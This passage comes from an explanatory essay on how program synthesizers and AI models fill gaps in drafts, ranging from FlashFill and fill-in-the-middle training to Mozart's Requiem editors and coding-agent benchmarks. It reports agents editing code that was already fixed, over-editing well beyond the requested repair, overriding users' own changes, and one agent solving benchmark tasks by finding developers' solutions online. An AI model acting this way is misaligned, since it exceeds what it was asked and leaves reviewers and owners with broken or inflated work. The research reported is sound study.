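|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | *b* = 1 | *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | Fails at *x* = 1, giving 1 instead of 3 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | *b* = 1 and *a* + *b* = 3 | *a* = 2, *b* = 1 | No failure |

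The input 0 fixes *b* but not *a*, because *a* is multiplied by zero. The solver can therefore choose any value for *a*, and here it tries 0. The counterexample then forces *a* to be 2. Two inputs determine the program for every *x*, since two points determine a straight line.

The method relies on most sketches needing only a few inputs, some ordinary and some awkward, to rule out every wrong completion. In a sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the computer worked out more than 1,024 constants after examining only 600 candidates. It did much worse on a program that adds two small numbers by looking up the answer in a table, because each input fixed only one entry and the solver needed every input. The checker also covers inputs only up to a limit the programmer sets.

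Many specifications, unlike the one for *a* and *b*, allow more than one answer. In another of Solar-Lezama's examples, the programmer wants a formula of the form *ax* + *by* + *c* whose value is at least 2*x* + *y* and at most 2*x* + *y* + 2. The computer returned 2*x* + *y*, but adding 1 or 2 would also have met both conditions. The solver may return any formula that passes, and nothing in the specification favours the one it returned. The finished formula doesn't show the programmer that other answers were possible.

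Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues promise fast code "without the fear of introducing bugs" in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, an early paper on the method. That is true of any bug the specification would expose, but a programmer who wanted 2*x* + *y* + 1 and didn't write that down would still get the wrong program.

### Guessing a rule from examples

Few spreadsheet users write specifications. In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) studied Excel help forums and found that people usually explained what they wanted by giving examples. He built a tool that does the same job as the forum's experts, and Microsoft included it in Excel 2013 as FlashFill. The user fills in a cell or two, then FlashFill looks for a program that would produce those results and runs it on the rest of the column.

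However many examples the user supplies, more than one rule will fit them, so the tool needs to rank the likelier rules first. If *f*(1) = 1 and *f*(2) = 4, then *f*(*x*) could be *x*² or 3*x* − 2. A third example would decide between these two, because they give 9 and 7 when *x* is 3. But *x*² + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) also gives 1, 4 and 9, and differs from *x*² only at the next value, where it gives 22 instead of 16.

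Gulwani wrote the first ranking by hand. It favoured simple programs and, among other things, ranked programs that find text by what surrounds it above those that count characters. He admitted that some of these choices were "subjective" but said they worked well.

Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, used tasks with known right answers to learn how to rank the programs that fit a user's examples. One user had a column of names and typed "Mr. Roger" beside "Roger". More than ten million programs fit that single example, partly because the "r" in "Mr." could be fixed text or a lower-case copy of the name's first letter. A program that copied the letter would turn the next name, Simon, into "Ms. Simon". Excel's FlashFill could avoid this error by always treating single letters as fixed text, but then it would fail a user who wants "Mark Sipser"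 shortened to "M.Sipser", where the "M" has to come from the name.

The learned ranking weighs many such clues. On more than 175 tasks from the forums and Microsoft's Excel team, it reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48, and one example was enough for 74% of the tasks. The ranking is a prior, like the assistant's initial belief that sales reports usually give net sales. It comes from what other Excel users wanted, so it should work best for people who want something ordinary.

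FlashFill also shows the user where it might be wrong. On each row, it runs the programs that fit the examples. Where their results differ, it enters the top-ranked program's result and highlights the cell, much like shading only the doubtful figures in Mara's report. If the programs agree on every row in the sheet, it doesn't matter which one the user meant. Mara's assistant can sometimes avoid the choice in the same way. Her rule might be to ignore all returns or only returns of online orders, but both rules give the same totals if the stores in East and West took back only online orders.

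That works only for the rows already in the sheet. Gulwani's colleague Ben Zorn wanted to count visits to the web pages in a directory called "pictures". He gave some examples, and the tool filled in the rest correctly, which surprised Gulwani because the tool had no way of looking for that word. It had counted slashes instead, because only the picture pages had six in their addresses. If somebody had later moved a page of publications one folder deeper, the same program would have counted it as a picture.

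### What types rule out

In many programming languages, each value has a *type*, such as a number, a piece of text or a list of dates. Programmers declare types mainly to catch mistakes, but the declarations also limit what can fill a gap in the code. A *typed hole* is a gap whose type the editor has worked out from the surrounding code. If that code requires a date, the finisher can rule out anything else.

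In *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes*, Blinn, Li and colleagues (2024) passed this information to language models using Hazel, a programming environment built around typed holes. In their main example, a developer is writing an app for painting with emoji and has typed only the heading of a function that takes the current picture and the user's latest action and returns the new picture. Other files define what a picture is and which actions exist. Given only the heading, a model invented plausible actions, such as undo, that the app didn't have. The researchers therefore had the editor look up the definitions, which list five actions, and add them to the model's instructions, along with the headings of existing functions that produce the right types of value.

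They tried this on five small apps, with 20 attempts at each, and ran tests that the model hadn't seen.

| What GPT-4 received with the unfinished function | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0% |
| Headings of related functions | 0% |
| Definitions of types | 12% |
| Both | 48% |
| Both, and up to two rounds of error messages | 76% |

Hazel is an obscure language, so GPT-4 had to learn much of it from the instructions, which partly explains the zeros. But in TypeScript, which is widely used, the score also rose from 0% to 80%. Searching the code for similar-looking text worked much less well, reaching 18% in Hazel even with error messages. The search kept returning part of a to-do list app that happened to use the same names, and GPT-4 then started writing a to-do list.

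When several completions have the right type, types can't show which one is intended. In one attempt, GPT-4 was supposed to write code that clears a square of the picture, but its code put a different emoji there. An emoji and a blank are both text, so the types matched. A smaller model even did worse on two of the five apps when it received the function headings as extra context, because it used functions that had the right type but were irrelevant to the task.

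In Mara's report, a type would establish that each total is an amount of money. That rules out a store's name, but it leaves open whether the total is gross or net sales, since both are amounts of money.

### Learning to fill the middle

Language models normally write from left to right, so they can't use what comes after a gap. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, solved this by rearranging some of the documents used for training. They cut each of these documents at two random points and moved the middle piece to the end, with markers to show which piece was which. "The cat sat on the mat" might become "The cat", "the mat", "sat on". The model still learns to predict each document from left to right, but by the time it reaches the middle it has seen both sides. It learns to estimate

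P(middle | beginning, end),

the probability of each possible middle given the text around it. To fill a real gap, the user's software supplies the text before and after it, followed by the marker that introduces a middle. The model then writes until it produces a marker for the end. Bavarian and colleagues rearranged half the training documents and found that the models were no worse at ordinary writing.

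Here the surrounding text is the only statement of intent, and the model has to guess the rest. Training rewards it for giving a high probability to whatever the original author wrote. Different authors write different things in similar places, so the model does best by learning how often each occurs. If seven out of ten reports like Mara's give net sales, it should put the chance of net sales at about 70%, unless something in her text suggests otherwise. An assistant that always chose the most likely completion would then also give net sales to the three authors in ten who wanted something else.

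The gaps used in training also differ from the gap in Mara's report. Bavarian and colleagues made them by removing random passages from existing text, so someone had already decided what went in each one. People tend to stop where they are unsure or haven't decided yet, and random cuts give a model few examples of such gaps.

Bavarian and colleagues also found that a gap often has many valid completions of different lengths, and that models were bad at stopping at the right point. In a list of sentences about animals, a model might keep adding animals that fitted but weren't needed. Numbering the items helped, since the numbers before and after the gap show how many belong in it, but it didn't completely solve the problem.

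### What coding agents gain from the rest of the project

Current coding agents can open other files, run the tests, and read the comments and the change history. A survey, *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), points out that code reviews and accepted changes often record a project's conventions. The measured gains from using all this material are mostly small.

Many projects now include a file of instructions for agents, often called AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects that had such files. Files written by the developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files written by AI models lowered it slightly, though either difference could be due to chance. Both kinds of file raised the cost of the work by roughly a fifth.

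The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned a particular tool for managing software packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise almost never. But the study measured success by tests of what the code did, which don't usually show whether an agent worked the way the developers preferred. The researchers had also used an AI model to rewrite the task descriptions to make them precise enough to test, which left less for the files to add. The study is therefore good evidence that these files don't help agents solve well-described problems, but much weaker evidence about whether they help an agent do things the owner's way. Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend the files for unusual conventions.

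*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs by two agents, though with only 17 tasks it could easily have missed a modest one. Khatri then examined the attempts that had nearly passed. In one, the task required code that renews a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that waits for a request to fail and then tries again. Khatri attributes this to poor design choices rather than missing information about the project. It also resembles a finisher pursuing the owner's aim by a different plan.

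A project's history seems to help a little more. *HAFixAgent* (2025) describes an agent that looks up earlier changes to the faulty lines before repairing them. This improved repairs with all three models tested, especially the two weaker ones, without raising the cost. In *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026), guiding an agent with past experience raised the share of tasks it solved from 76.4% to 77.8% or 78.4%, depending on the strategy.

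AI agents often produce one large change that serves several purposes. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, split 453 such changes, all of which had broken something, into small steps with a message explaining each. Two other agents then tried to fix what the changes had broken. With the steps to read, one agent's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and the other's from 30.8% to 36.0%. The agents were also told which step had probably caused the fault, so the improvement can't be attributed to the messages alone.

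The agents used the messages to decide which behaviour to leave alone. In one attempt, a misleading message led an agent to keep doubting a correct repair. An AI agent wrote these messages afterwards by looking at the code, so they record what it thought each change was for. A message the original programmer wrote at the time would be better evidence, though programmers write misleading messages too.

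Experience from earlier tasks can also mislead. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent memories of its earlier work on the same project. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, its success rate rose from 35.3% to roughly 38–42%, depending on the memory system and the amount of irrelevant history. But the memories also made it fail tasks it could otherwise solve, mainly because it reused earlier solutions without checking that they applied. Giving the agent the full record of its past work instead of a condensed memory saved many steps, as it did for the agents that took over from one another in KC and Budathoki's study.

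Chen and colleagues had to block the agent's access to most of the web. On a larger set of tasks, the agent solved 73% with the block and 93% without it, because it often found the developers' own solution online. An assistant that found a finished copy of Mara's report would be right to use it, but doing so wouldn't show that the assistant could infer what she wanted.

### A report that passes every check

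Suppose Mara's report were a spreadsheet with built-in checks. Every store in the records must appear exactly once, the names must be in alphabetical order, and each total must equal the sum of the figures above it. The assistant could pass every check by filling in East and West with gross sales, or by using net sales throughout, but at most one of those versions is what Mara intended.

The owner could add a check that all four regions treat returns the same way, but only if it occurred to her that somebody might do otherwise. People are least likely to write down what they take for granted, so a specification tends to leave out some of the things its owner would most readily insist on. Failing a correct check shows that a completion is wrong, but passing every check shows only that the owner hasn't ruled it out.

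More checks of the same kind wouldn't help, because both versions would pass them. The assistant needs a case where the two versions differ, like the input 1 in the sketching example. If Mara supplies the figure she would enter for one West store with a lot of returns, that will probably settle how to treat returns in both regions. A figure for a store with no returns wouldn't settle it, just as the input 0 didn't settle *a*.

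## Whether a flaw in the draft is a mistake or a choice

If Mara isn't there to supply that figure, the assistant has to decide whether leaving out returns was deliberate and should continue, or was a mistake. Any feature of a draft that looks wrong raises the same question. Musicians have faced it for two centuries with Mozart's Requiem, where they also have to work out who made each mistake.

### Mozart, Süssmayr and three editors

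When Mozart died in December 1791, he had finished only the opening movement of his Requiem. He had drafted most of what comes next, including the first eight bars of the Lacrimosa. The Boston Symphony Orchestra's *Mozart Requiem* explains that he usually wrote out the voices, the bass and perhaps the leading string part, then went back to fill in the rest. His widow, Constanze, needed a complete score for the count who had commissioned it. One of Mozart's pupils started the work and gave up, and another, Franz Xaver Süssmayr, finished it in 1792.

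The two people who knew most about the completion disagreed about how much of it was Mozart's. According to the programme note *Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart 1756–1791*, Süssmayr said he had composed the Sanctus, the Benedictus, the Agnus Dei and the rest of the Lacrimosa himself. Constanze said he had used sketches by Mozart. Both had a motive for what they said, since Süssmayr wanted credit and Constanze had a Mozart Requiem to sell. A fault in the Sanctus could therefore be Süssmayr's own, or he could have mishandled a good idea of Mozart's.

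Three modern editors dealt with the faults they heard in different ways.

| | Franz Beyer (1970s) | Richard Maunder (1988) | Robert Levin (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Revised it to sound more like Mozart | Rewrote it from Mozart's manuscript, using the late operas as a guide | Kept its outline and adjusted details |
| Sanctus and Benedictus | Kept them with small changes | Left them out | Kept them, with a longer fugue on "Osanna" |
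| Agnus Dei | Kept it with small changes | Kept it | Kept it with adjustments |
| Amen after the Lacrimosa | Kept Süssmayr's two chords | Wrote a fugue from a sketch by Mozart | Wrote a fugue from the same sketch |

Beyer mostly blamed Süssmayr's scoring and left the underlying music alone. Levin found more to correct but still thought the structure was worth keeping. Maunder judged whole movements, rejecting the Sanctus and Benedictus as Süssmayr's work. He thought the Agnus Dei originated with Mozart, partly because its bass line resembles the opening of the Requiem and other passages resemble an earlier Mozart mass, K. 220.

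Simon Andrews, who has made his own completion, examines these resemblances in *Agnus Dei* (2022). He points out that one of the shared chord progressions was common at the time, so Süssmayr could easily have written it without Mozart's help. The Agnus Dei also contains parallel fifths, a fault in which two voices move together while staying five notes apart. The corresponding point in the mass has none, so if the passage goes back to Mozart, someone else seems to have introduced the fault.

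The start of the Sanctus has a similar fault. Süssmayr set the voices so high that they have to leap up from the previous movement in parallel octaves and fifths. Bärenreiter, which publishes a newer completion by Michael Ostrzyga, says that no other sacred work by Mozart contains such a transition. This is good evidence against Mozart's authorship, but an editor who assumes that Mozart never made mistakes will blame Süssmayr for every fault, including any that were Mozart's own.

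Maunder and Levin agreed about the Amen because they had Mozart's sketch for an Amen fugue as evidence. A scholar found it in the 1960s on the same page as a sketch for another movement of the Requiem. The fugue's theme is the Requiem's main theme turned upside down. H. C. Robbins Landon still thought the fugue might belong to a different mass.

An editor can recognize some faults as mistakes without a theory about the author. In *Requiem aeternam* (2022), Andrews reports that Beyer counted 21 transposing errors, where the writer forgot to allow for an instrument that sounds at a different pitch from the written note. Scholars disagree about whose handwriting it is, but an editor can correct the wrong notes anyway, because nobody would have intended them.

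Süssmayr's "Osanna" is harder to classify. The fugue appears first in D major and returns after the Benedictus in B flat, although listeners would expect the same key both times. Beyer left it in two keys. Levin wrote a new passage leading back to D, but Gramophone's *Mozart Requiem* says it doesn't work and prefers Süssmayr's version, gently modified. Whatever its merits, the change of key can't be a slip, because Süssmayr wrote the music out again in the new key when he could have marked the repeat with a few words, as Mozart had done for another fugue.

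### When flawed code leads to more flawed code

Programmers can often test whether code is wrong, so researchers have been able to measure what AI models do with a flawed draft.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports an experiment with Codex, a model that OpenAI trained to write code. The researchers put three solved examples before each new problem, with solutions that were either correct or contained subtle bugs, such as counting one item too few. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. The examples were separate programs, so the extra bugs can't be justified as following a plan.

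One possible explanation, from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), is that buggy code in the training data probably tends to come before more buggy code, so a model trained to predict what comes next will expect more bugs. Larger models still wrote more correct code overall, but they fell further short of what they could do with clean examples.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the flaws inside the unfinished program, rather than next to the task as in the Codex test. They were small changes that would probably cause a fault once somebody completed the program. On one set of problems, the four models tested correctly completed 41% to 55% of the original programs, but only 0.5% to 3.1% of the changed ones. Often a model wrote the same completion as before, apparently ignoring the change. In other cases it may have detected the change but failed to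 work around it. Ignoring the change would also worry an owner who had made it on purpose.

A model can also write a flaw that isn't in the draft. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 places in Java projects where a programmer had written a faulty line that was later corrected. They gave seven models the code up to that line and compared the next line each model wrote with the faulty version and the correction. On average, a model produced 151 lines that matched or resembled the correction, 149 that matched or resembled the original fault, and the rest resembled neither. GPT-4 reproduced the correct line exactly 12% of the time, compared with 30% for ordinary lines of the same kind. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did about as badly, with 192 correct lines and 178 faulty ones.

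In one of their examples, a program compares two shapes, *p1* and *p2*. The programmer wrote a line that reads the outline of *p1*, then a second line that should have read the outline of *p2* but read *p1* again. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. The programmer had presumably copied the first line and forgotten to change it, much as Mara may have copied her North table to make the South one.

Some of this was memory, since the projects are public and well known, and when GPT-4o wrote a faulty line, it exactly copied the historical fault 83% of the time. On a newer collection of bugs, which the model was less likely to have seen, only about a fifth of its faulty lines were exact copies, but it still wrote slightly more faulty lines than correct ones. People seem to get these lines wrong for reasons that also mislead a model. However, Guo and colleagues scored the lines by how similar they looked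 and didn't run them, so a correct line in an unusual form could count as wrong.

### When the owner's own change is wrong

A draft may also change while an assistant is working on it. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, found that users changed the code themselves in 59% of recorded sessions with coding agents. They built a test called SWE-Touch, in which a simulated user makes a plausible but wrong change.

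The agent has to fix a real bug in open-source software. Beforehand, another AI model writes an edit of about seven lines that looks sensible but conflicts with the fix. The researchers kept an edit only if the official fix failed its tests with the edit in place. When the agent reaches the relevant code, the edit appears with a message from the user. This can happen up to three times.

The edits reduced the share of tasks solved by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models. The strongest models lost the least, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT 5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%. Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5 points. Seven of the models also received harmless edits, which changed their average by only 0.1 points, so the interruption itself didn't cause the drop.

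Tan and colleagues then looked at the runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without the edit. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Opus 4.8 left that code active in only 17% of its failures, and more often replaced it with something else that was also wrong.

The makers of the two leading models have since released newer ones, which may do even better on short repairs. The results on longer work are less encouraging. Neither model lost any points on 25 long tasks from one collection, but they lost 10 and 8 points on 25 from another. Those losses come from only five and four runs out of 50, so the true losses could be much smaller or larger.

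SWE-Touch assumes that the task's tests define what the user wants. That makes the scoring clear, but a real user who makes the same change three times, and announces it each time, probably intends it. An agent that kept the change and explained why it conflicted with the task would fail, though many owners would prefer that to an agent that quietly undid their work.

### Code that is already fixed

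An assistant can also see a fault where there isn't one, especially if it has been told to expect one. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of software bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the program alone, though agents could add tests or comments. The five models tested made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

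The researchers then tried other instructions on two of the models. One told the agent to reproduce the bug first, and to report back without changing anything if the bug was gone. They also used this instruction on 150 tasks where a weaker model had attempted a repair and failed, so the code still needed work. The table shows how often each model left the code unchanged.

| State of the code | Model | Bug report only | Told to check, and to stop if the bug was gone |
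|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, so leaving it alone was right | Sonnet 4.6 | 65.0% | 80.5% |
| Fixed, so leaving it alone was right | GPT-5.4 mini | 60.5% | 88.5% |
| Partly or wrongly fixed, so leaving it alone was wrong | Sonnet 4.6 | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Partly or wrongly fixed, so leaving it alone was wrong | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.3% | 93.6% |

The instruction helped with the fixed code mainly because it made stopping count as success. When the researchers told the agents to reproduce the bug but didn't mention stopping, Sonnet 4.6 did no better than before and GPT-5.4 mini did worse. Yet with this shorter instruction, Sonnet 4.6 detected that the bug was gone about as often as with the full one (79.5% and 81.0%), and it often changed the code anyway.

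For the same reason, the instruction did harm when the code was only partly fixed. It made both models more likely to stop, but no better at telling a good repair from a bad one. Even without it, both had left the badly repaired code alone more often than the properly repaired code, GPT-5.4 mini by almost 17 percentage points. A partial repair may also remove the symptom described in the report, so that an agent trying to reproduce the bug finds nothing. The two models solved only about a quarter of these hard tasks when they started from the original code, and 8.7% and 5.3% when they started from the bad repair.

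Longer reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left fixed code alone 61.5% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a gap that could be due to chance. Evidence from outside the program was more useful. When the project already contained a test for the bug, the two models left fixed code alone 72.7% and 70.0% of the time. Without the change history and a ready-made setup for running the program, the figures fell to 50.0% and 52.5%. Sonnet 4.6 checked the history in 64% of the runs where it rightly made no change, but in only 31% of the runs where it made a needless change.

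If Mara asks her assistant to correct the totals, it may find errors that aren't there, and if she says the totals are probably fine, it may miss a real mistake. Either way, it needs evidence beyond the wording of her request.

### Signs that the owner meant it

Four kinds of evidence can help show that an odd feature was a choice. As in the calculation for Mara's totals, each is useful only if we would be more likely to see it when the feature was a choice than when it was a mistake.

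*The feature recurs in places the owner wrote independently.* People seldom make the same slip twice, so recurrence suggests a choice. Bärenreiter applies the reverse reasoning to the Sanctus, arguing that the awkward transition is probably not a choice because it appears nowhere else in Mozart's sacred music. This inference is weaker, because owners sometimes try something for the first time. Recurrence also can't rule out a misunderstanding, since someone who wrongly believes that returns belong in another report will leave them out every time.

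A comment or test that supports an apparent flaw is often the best evidence that the flaw was deliberate, provided somebody wrote the comment or test with that feature in mind. If a programmer runs a faulty function and saves the result as the expected answer, the test will fail when someone fixes the fault. A comment can also be out of date, so the assistant should check whether it still describes the code beside it.

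*It took effort to produce.* Süssmayr's second "Osanna" clearly meets this test, because nobody writes a fugue out in another key by accident. The parallel fifths don't, since a composer in a hurry can write them without noticing. An omission will usually fail the test too, even if the owner made it on purpose.

If the owner reworked a passage and kept its odd feature, they probably saw it and were content with it. Changes elsewhere in the document are much weaker evidence of this. Revision can also introduce mistakes, as when Mahler miscopied a bass note from his own sketch. The evidence that a feature is a choice is strongest when somebody has removed it and the owner has put it back. By that standard, the simulated user in SWE-Touch was making a choice.

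A feature that passes all four may still be a bad idea. The signs help the assistant tell whether it disagrees with Mara or has caught an error she would be glad to hear about.

### What the signs say about the missing returns

Mara left returns out of two totals, but if she copied the table, the second omission adds little evidence that she did it on purpose. One of her earlier reports would be better evidence, unless she started this one from the same file.

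The assistant should next look for anything she wrote about the totals. The heading "Gross sales" would almost certainly mean she left out returns on purpose, while "Sales" would fit either a choice or a mistake. "Net sales" above a total that ignores returns would suggest a mistake, unless the heading came from an old template.

If the sales records list returns separately, Mara could have left them out just by overlooking them, so the omission is very weak evidence that she chose to. But if the records give sales with returns already subtracted, she had to add the returns back to reach her totals, and she is unlikely to have done that by accident.

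The file's history could also help. Suppose she corrected one store's figure in North and the total updated itself. She may not have looked at how the spreadsheet calculated the total, so her leaving the rule unchanged is weak evidence that she intended it. If she had a column for returns on Monday and deleted it before starting South, she had at least thought about returns, though she might have deleted the column only because it made the table too wide.

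Some errors need no investigation. Suppose Mara swapped two digits and typed one store's sales as 4,870 when the records say 4,780. The assistant can be as sure that this is a mistake as Beyer was about the transposing errors. It may never be that sure about the missing returns. If the search turns up nothing, the assistant can still use her rule for East and West, but it should say in its note that it calculated the new totals the same way as the old ones and doesn't know whether she meant to leave returns out.

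## What AI models change in the work they are given

AI models often change parts of a draft that nobody asked them to touch, including, as we saw, code that someone had already fixed. The case for improvement depends on a finisher's changes usually helping the owner, and so far we have also assumed that Mara's assistant changes her work only after considering what she wants. Researchers have measured how large models' unrequested changes are and, less often, whether they help the owner.

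### Sixty lines to fix one

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small faults in each of 400 short, working Python functions, such as changing "less than or equal to" to "less than". Having planted the faults, the researchers knew how small a repair could be. Undoing them never required changing more than two lines, and in half the functions it required changing only one token (a word, number or symbol of code).

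They measured over-editing by the *excess edit distance*:

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

*C* is the corrupted function, *G* is the original and *M* is the model's repair. The distance *d* is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. It ignores comments and layout. If *E* is zero, the model changed no more than the known repair did.

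Suppose a faulty function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. Replacing that token gives a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. A model that also adds 25 tokens to check the input makes 26 changes and leaves a function of 125 tokens, so its distance is 26/125, or about 0.21. The excess over the one-token repair is about 0.20, close to the average of 0.195 that Zhu and colleagues found across 50 model settings, counting only repairs that passed the tests.

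Average excess varied widely between models. It was 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.30 for GPT-5.5, though both repaired more than 80% of the functions. In one task with a single faulty line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and wrote 60 new ones. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have since had successors, but newer models in the study weren't always more restrained than the ones they replaced.

To see what the models were adding, the researchers had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 largest over-edits from five models. An over-edit could belong to several categories.

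| Kind of change | Share of the 530 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra checks and fallbacks | 64% | Code to handle several other kinds of input |
| Solving the task again in a different way | 63% | Replacing a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
| Changing what the function produces | 35% | Saving measurements as one block instead of one record per line |
| New features | 24% | A legend, a grid and extra lines on a chart |
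| Backup resources | 3% | A built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

These extreme cases made up about 6% of the five models' working repairs. About a third of the working repairs were no larger than the known repair.

Three experienced developers also compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. When most of them preferred the same repair, it was the one with the lower excess distance 95% of the time for ease of review and 97% of the time for faithfulness to the original. A high excess distance usually meant that a repair contained unnecessary edits, but not always. In a separate check of 100 such repairs, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and four were unclear.

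The unnecessary changes mainly burden whoever reviews the result. The reviewer of GPT-5.4's repair has to read 60 new lines to find the one that mattered. The tests don't help much, because they also passed without the other lines. The third row of the table is the most worrying, because any other program that reads those measurements one line at a time may stop working even though the repaired function passes every test.

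### Asking the model to change less

Zhu and colleagues then added a short instruction to the request to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 settings. Most models also repaired slightly more of the functions, and the overall share repaired rose from 81.5% to 83.7%.

Zhu and colleagues think the models otherwise behave as if asked for robust code. The ordinary request may have encouraged this, since it ended "Fix and complete my function", and a model could take "complete" as an invitation to add things. A request to finish a draft uses much the same word.

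About two thirds of the excess remained even with the extra instruction. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, where they told nine models to make minimal edits to 5,751 programs with up to four faulty lines each. They measured *precision*, roughly the share of a model's edits that the repair needed, and *recall*, the share of faults it fixed. A model that changes ten lines to fix two faulty ones has a recall of 100% but a precision of about 20%.

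Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest precision, at 72%. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests just as often, on 76% of programs, but its precision was only 40%. The researchers had removed 1,838 programs that most of the models repaired perfectly, so precision would be higher on a normal mix of bugs. Letting models try again or run the tests themselves helped them pass more often but didn't make their edits more precise. This makes sense because a model can see from a failed test that something is still wrong, but it gets no feedback when it has changed too much.

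Some changes seem to reflect only the model's own taste. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, had five models write functions for open-source Rust projects, then asked each model to make requested changes to its own code and to the others'. The four models with publicly available weights changed other models' code more than their own in 14 of 16 comparisons, although only seven of the differences were statistically significant. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no such pattern. In one case, a model making an unrelated change also renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td", with no benefit. The comparison is imperfect because each model's own code included only functions it had written correctly, but it is relevant here because every draft a person hands over is also work the model didn't write.

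Developers can train models to make fewer unnecessary edits. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded a small model only for passing the tests, its excess editing averaged 0.189. When they also penalised excess editing, the average fell to 0.050 and the model repaired slightly more programs. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also made repairs more precise by rewarding small edits. But a model trained this way may leave work unfinished. Zhong and colleagues roughly halved the size of another small model's edits with such training, but the model returned a fifth of the functions unchanged, although every one needed a change. It also sometimes failed to apply a new name throughout the code when that was the whole task.

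### When the model does better without the draft

Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, tested three OpenAI models on people's real programming mistakes. Seven programmers gave the researchers about 3,000 submissions to Codeforces, a website that sets programming problems and tests the answers automatically. The researchers paired failed submissions with later successful ones by the same person, and kept a pair only if the two programs were at least 60% alike, so that the second was probably a repair and not a fresh start. They used 356 of these pairs in the tests.

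They calculated how similar two programs are by dividing the number of lines kept by the total number kept, deleted and added. Their main measure is the similarity between the failed program and the AI's version, divided by the similarity between the failed program and the programmer's own fix. A ratio below 1 means that the AI preserved less than the programmer did. For example, if a programmer replaces one line of a 20-line program, that keeps 19 lines, deletes one and adds one, so the similarity is 19/21, or 0.90. If the AI replaces four lines, its similarity is 16/24, or 0.67, and the ratio is about 0.74.

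The models were tested with three instructions. The first asked them to fix the bug while changing as few lines as possible. The second was a longer version of the first, tuned automatically to produce correct fixes that preserved the original program. The third gave them only the problem, without the failed program. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1, the strongest model tested.

| Similarity of the programmer's own fix | Ratio, simple request | Ratio, tuned request | Solved, simple request | Solved, tuned request | Solved from scratch |
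|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 1.02 | 1.20 | 83% | 77% | 97% |
| 70–80% | 0.94 | 0.96 | 91% | 91% | 97% |
| 80–90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 86% | 77% | 98% |
| 90–100% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 95% | 90% | 93% |

The last column is the best evidence in these studies for ignoring a draft. GPT-5.1 solved more problems without the failed program unless that program was very close to correct. Some of the problems and their solutions may have been in its training data, which would help most when it started from scratch. More importantly, a Codeforces problem states everything a correct answer must do, so the model loses no information about the goal when it ignores the failed program. But if Mara's assistant ignored her draft, it would lose nearly everything it knows about what she wants.

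With the tuned request, models preserved more than with the simple one but usually solved fewer problems. Zhu and colleagues found that asking for preservation helped, but they compared a mild request to preserve the code with no such request. Stoica and colleagues never tested a model that was free to fix the program however it liked. Even their simple request included the warning that "the more lines you change, the more points you lose", and the tuned one added further rules. A short reminder may help a model focus on the fault, but Stoica and colleagues suspect that a long list of rules distracts it from the problem.

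The drafts also differed. Zhu and colleagues started with working code, so a tiny repair always existed. When they limited one model to three changed lines, it repaired about as many functions as it did with no limit. A failed Codeforces program may need changes to a third of its lines, and a model that tries to keep most of the program may be unable to correct it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned request also led to slightly fewer solved problems when the programmer's own fix was tiny, though the difference was only about six programs out of 115.

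Stoica and colleagues suggest insisting on minimal edits only when the necessary change is small. That is reasonable, but an assistant often can't tell how much a draft needs to change until it has worked out what is wrong.

### What happens to an essay

An essay has no tests to pass, so it is harder to say which changes are unnecessary. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared AI revisions of 86 student essays with the students' own revisions. The essays were about self-driving cars and were written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five kinds of instruction.

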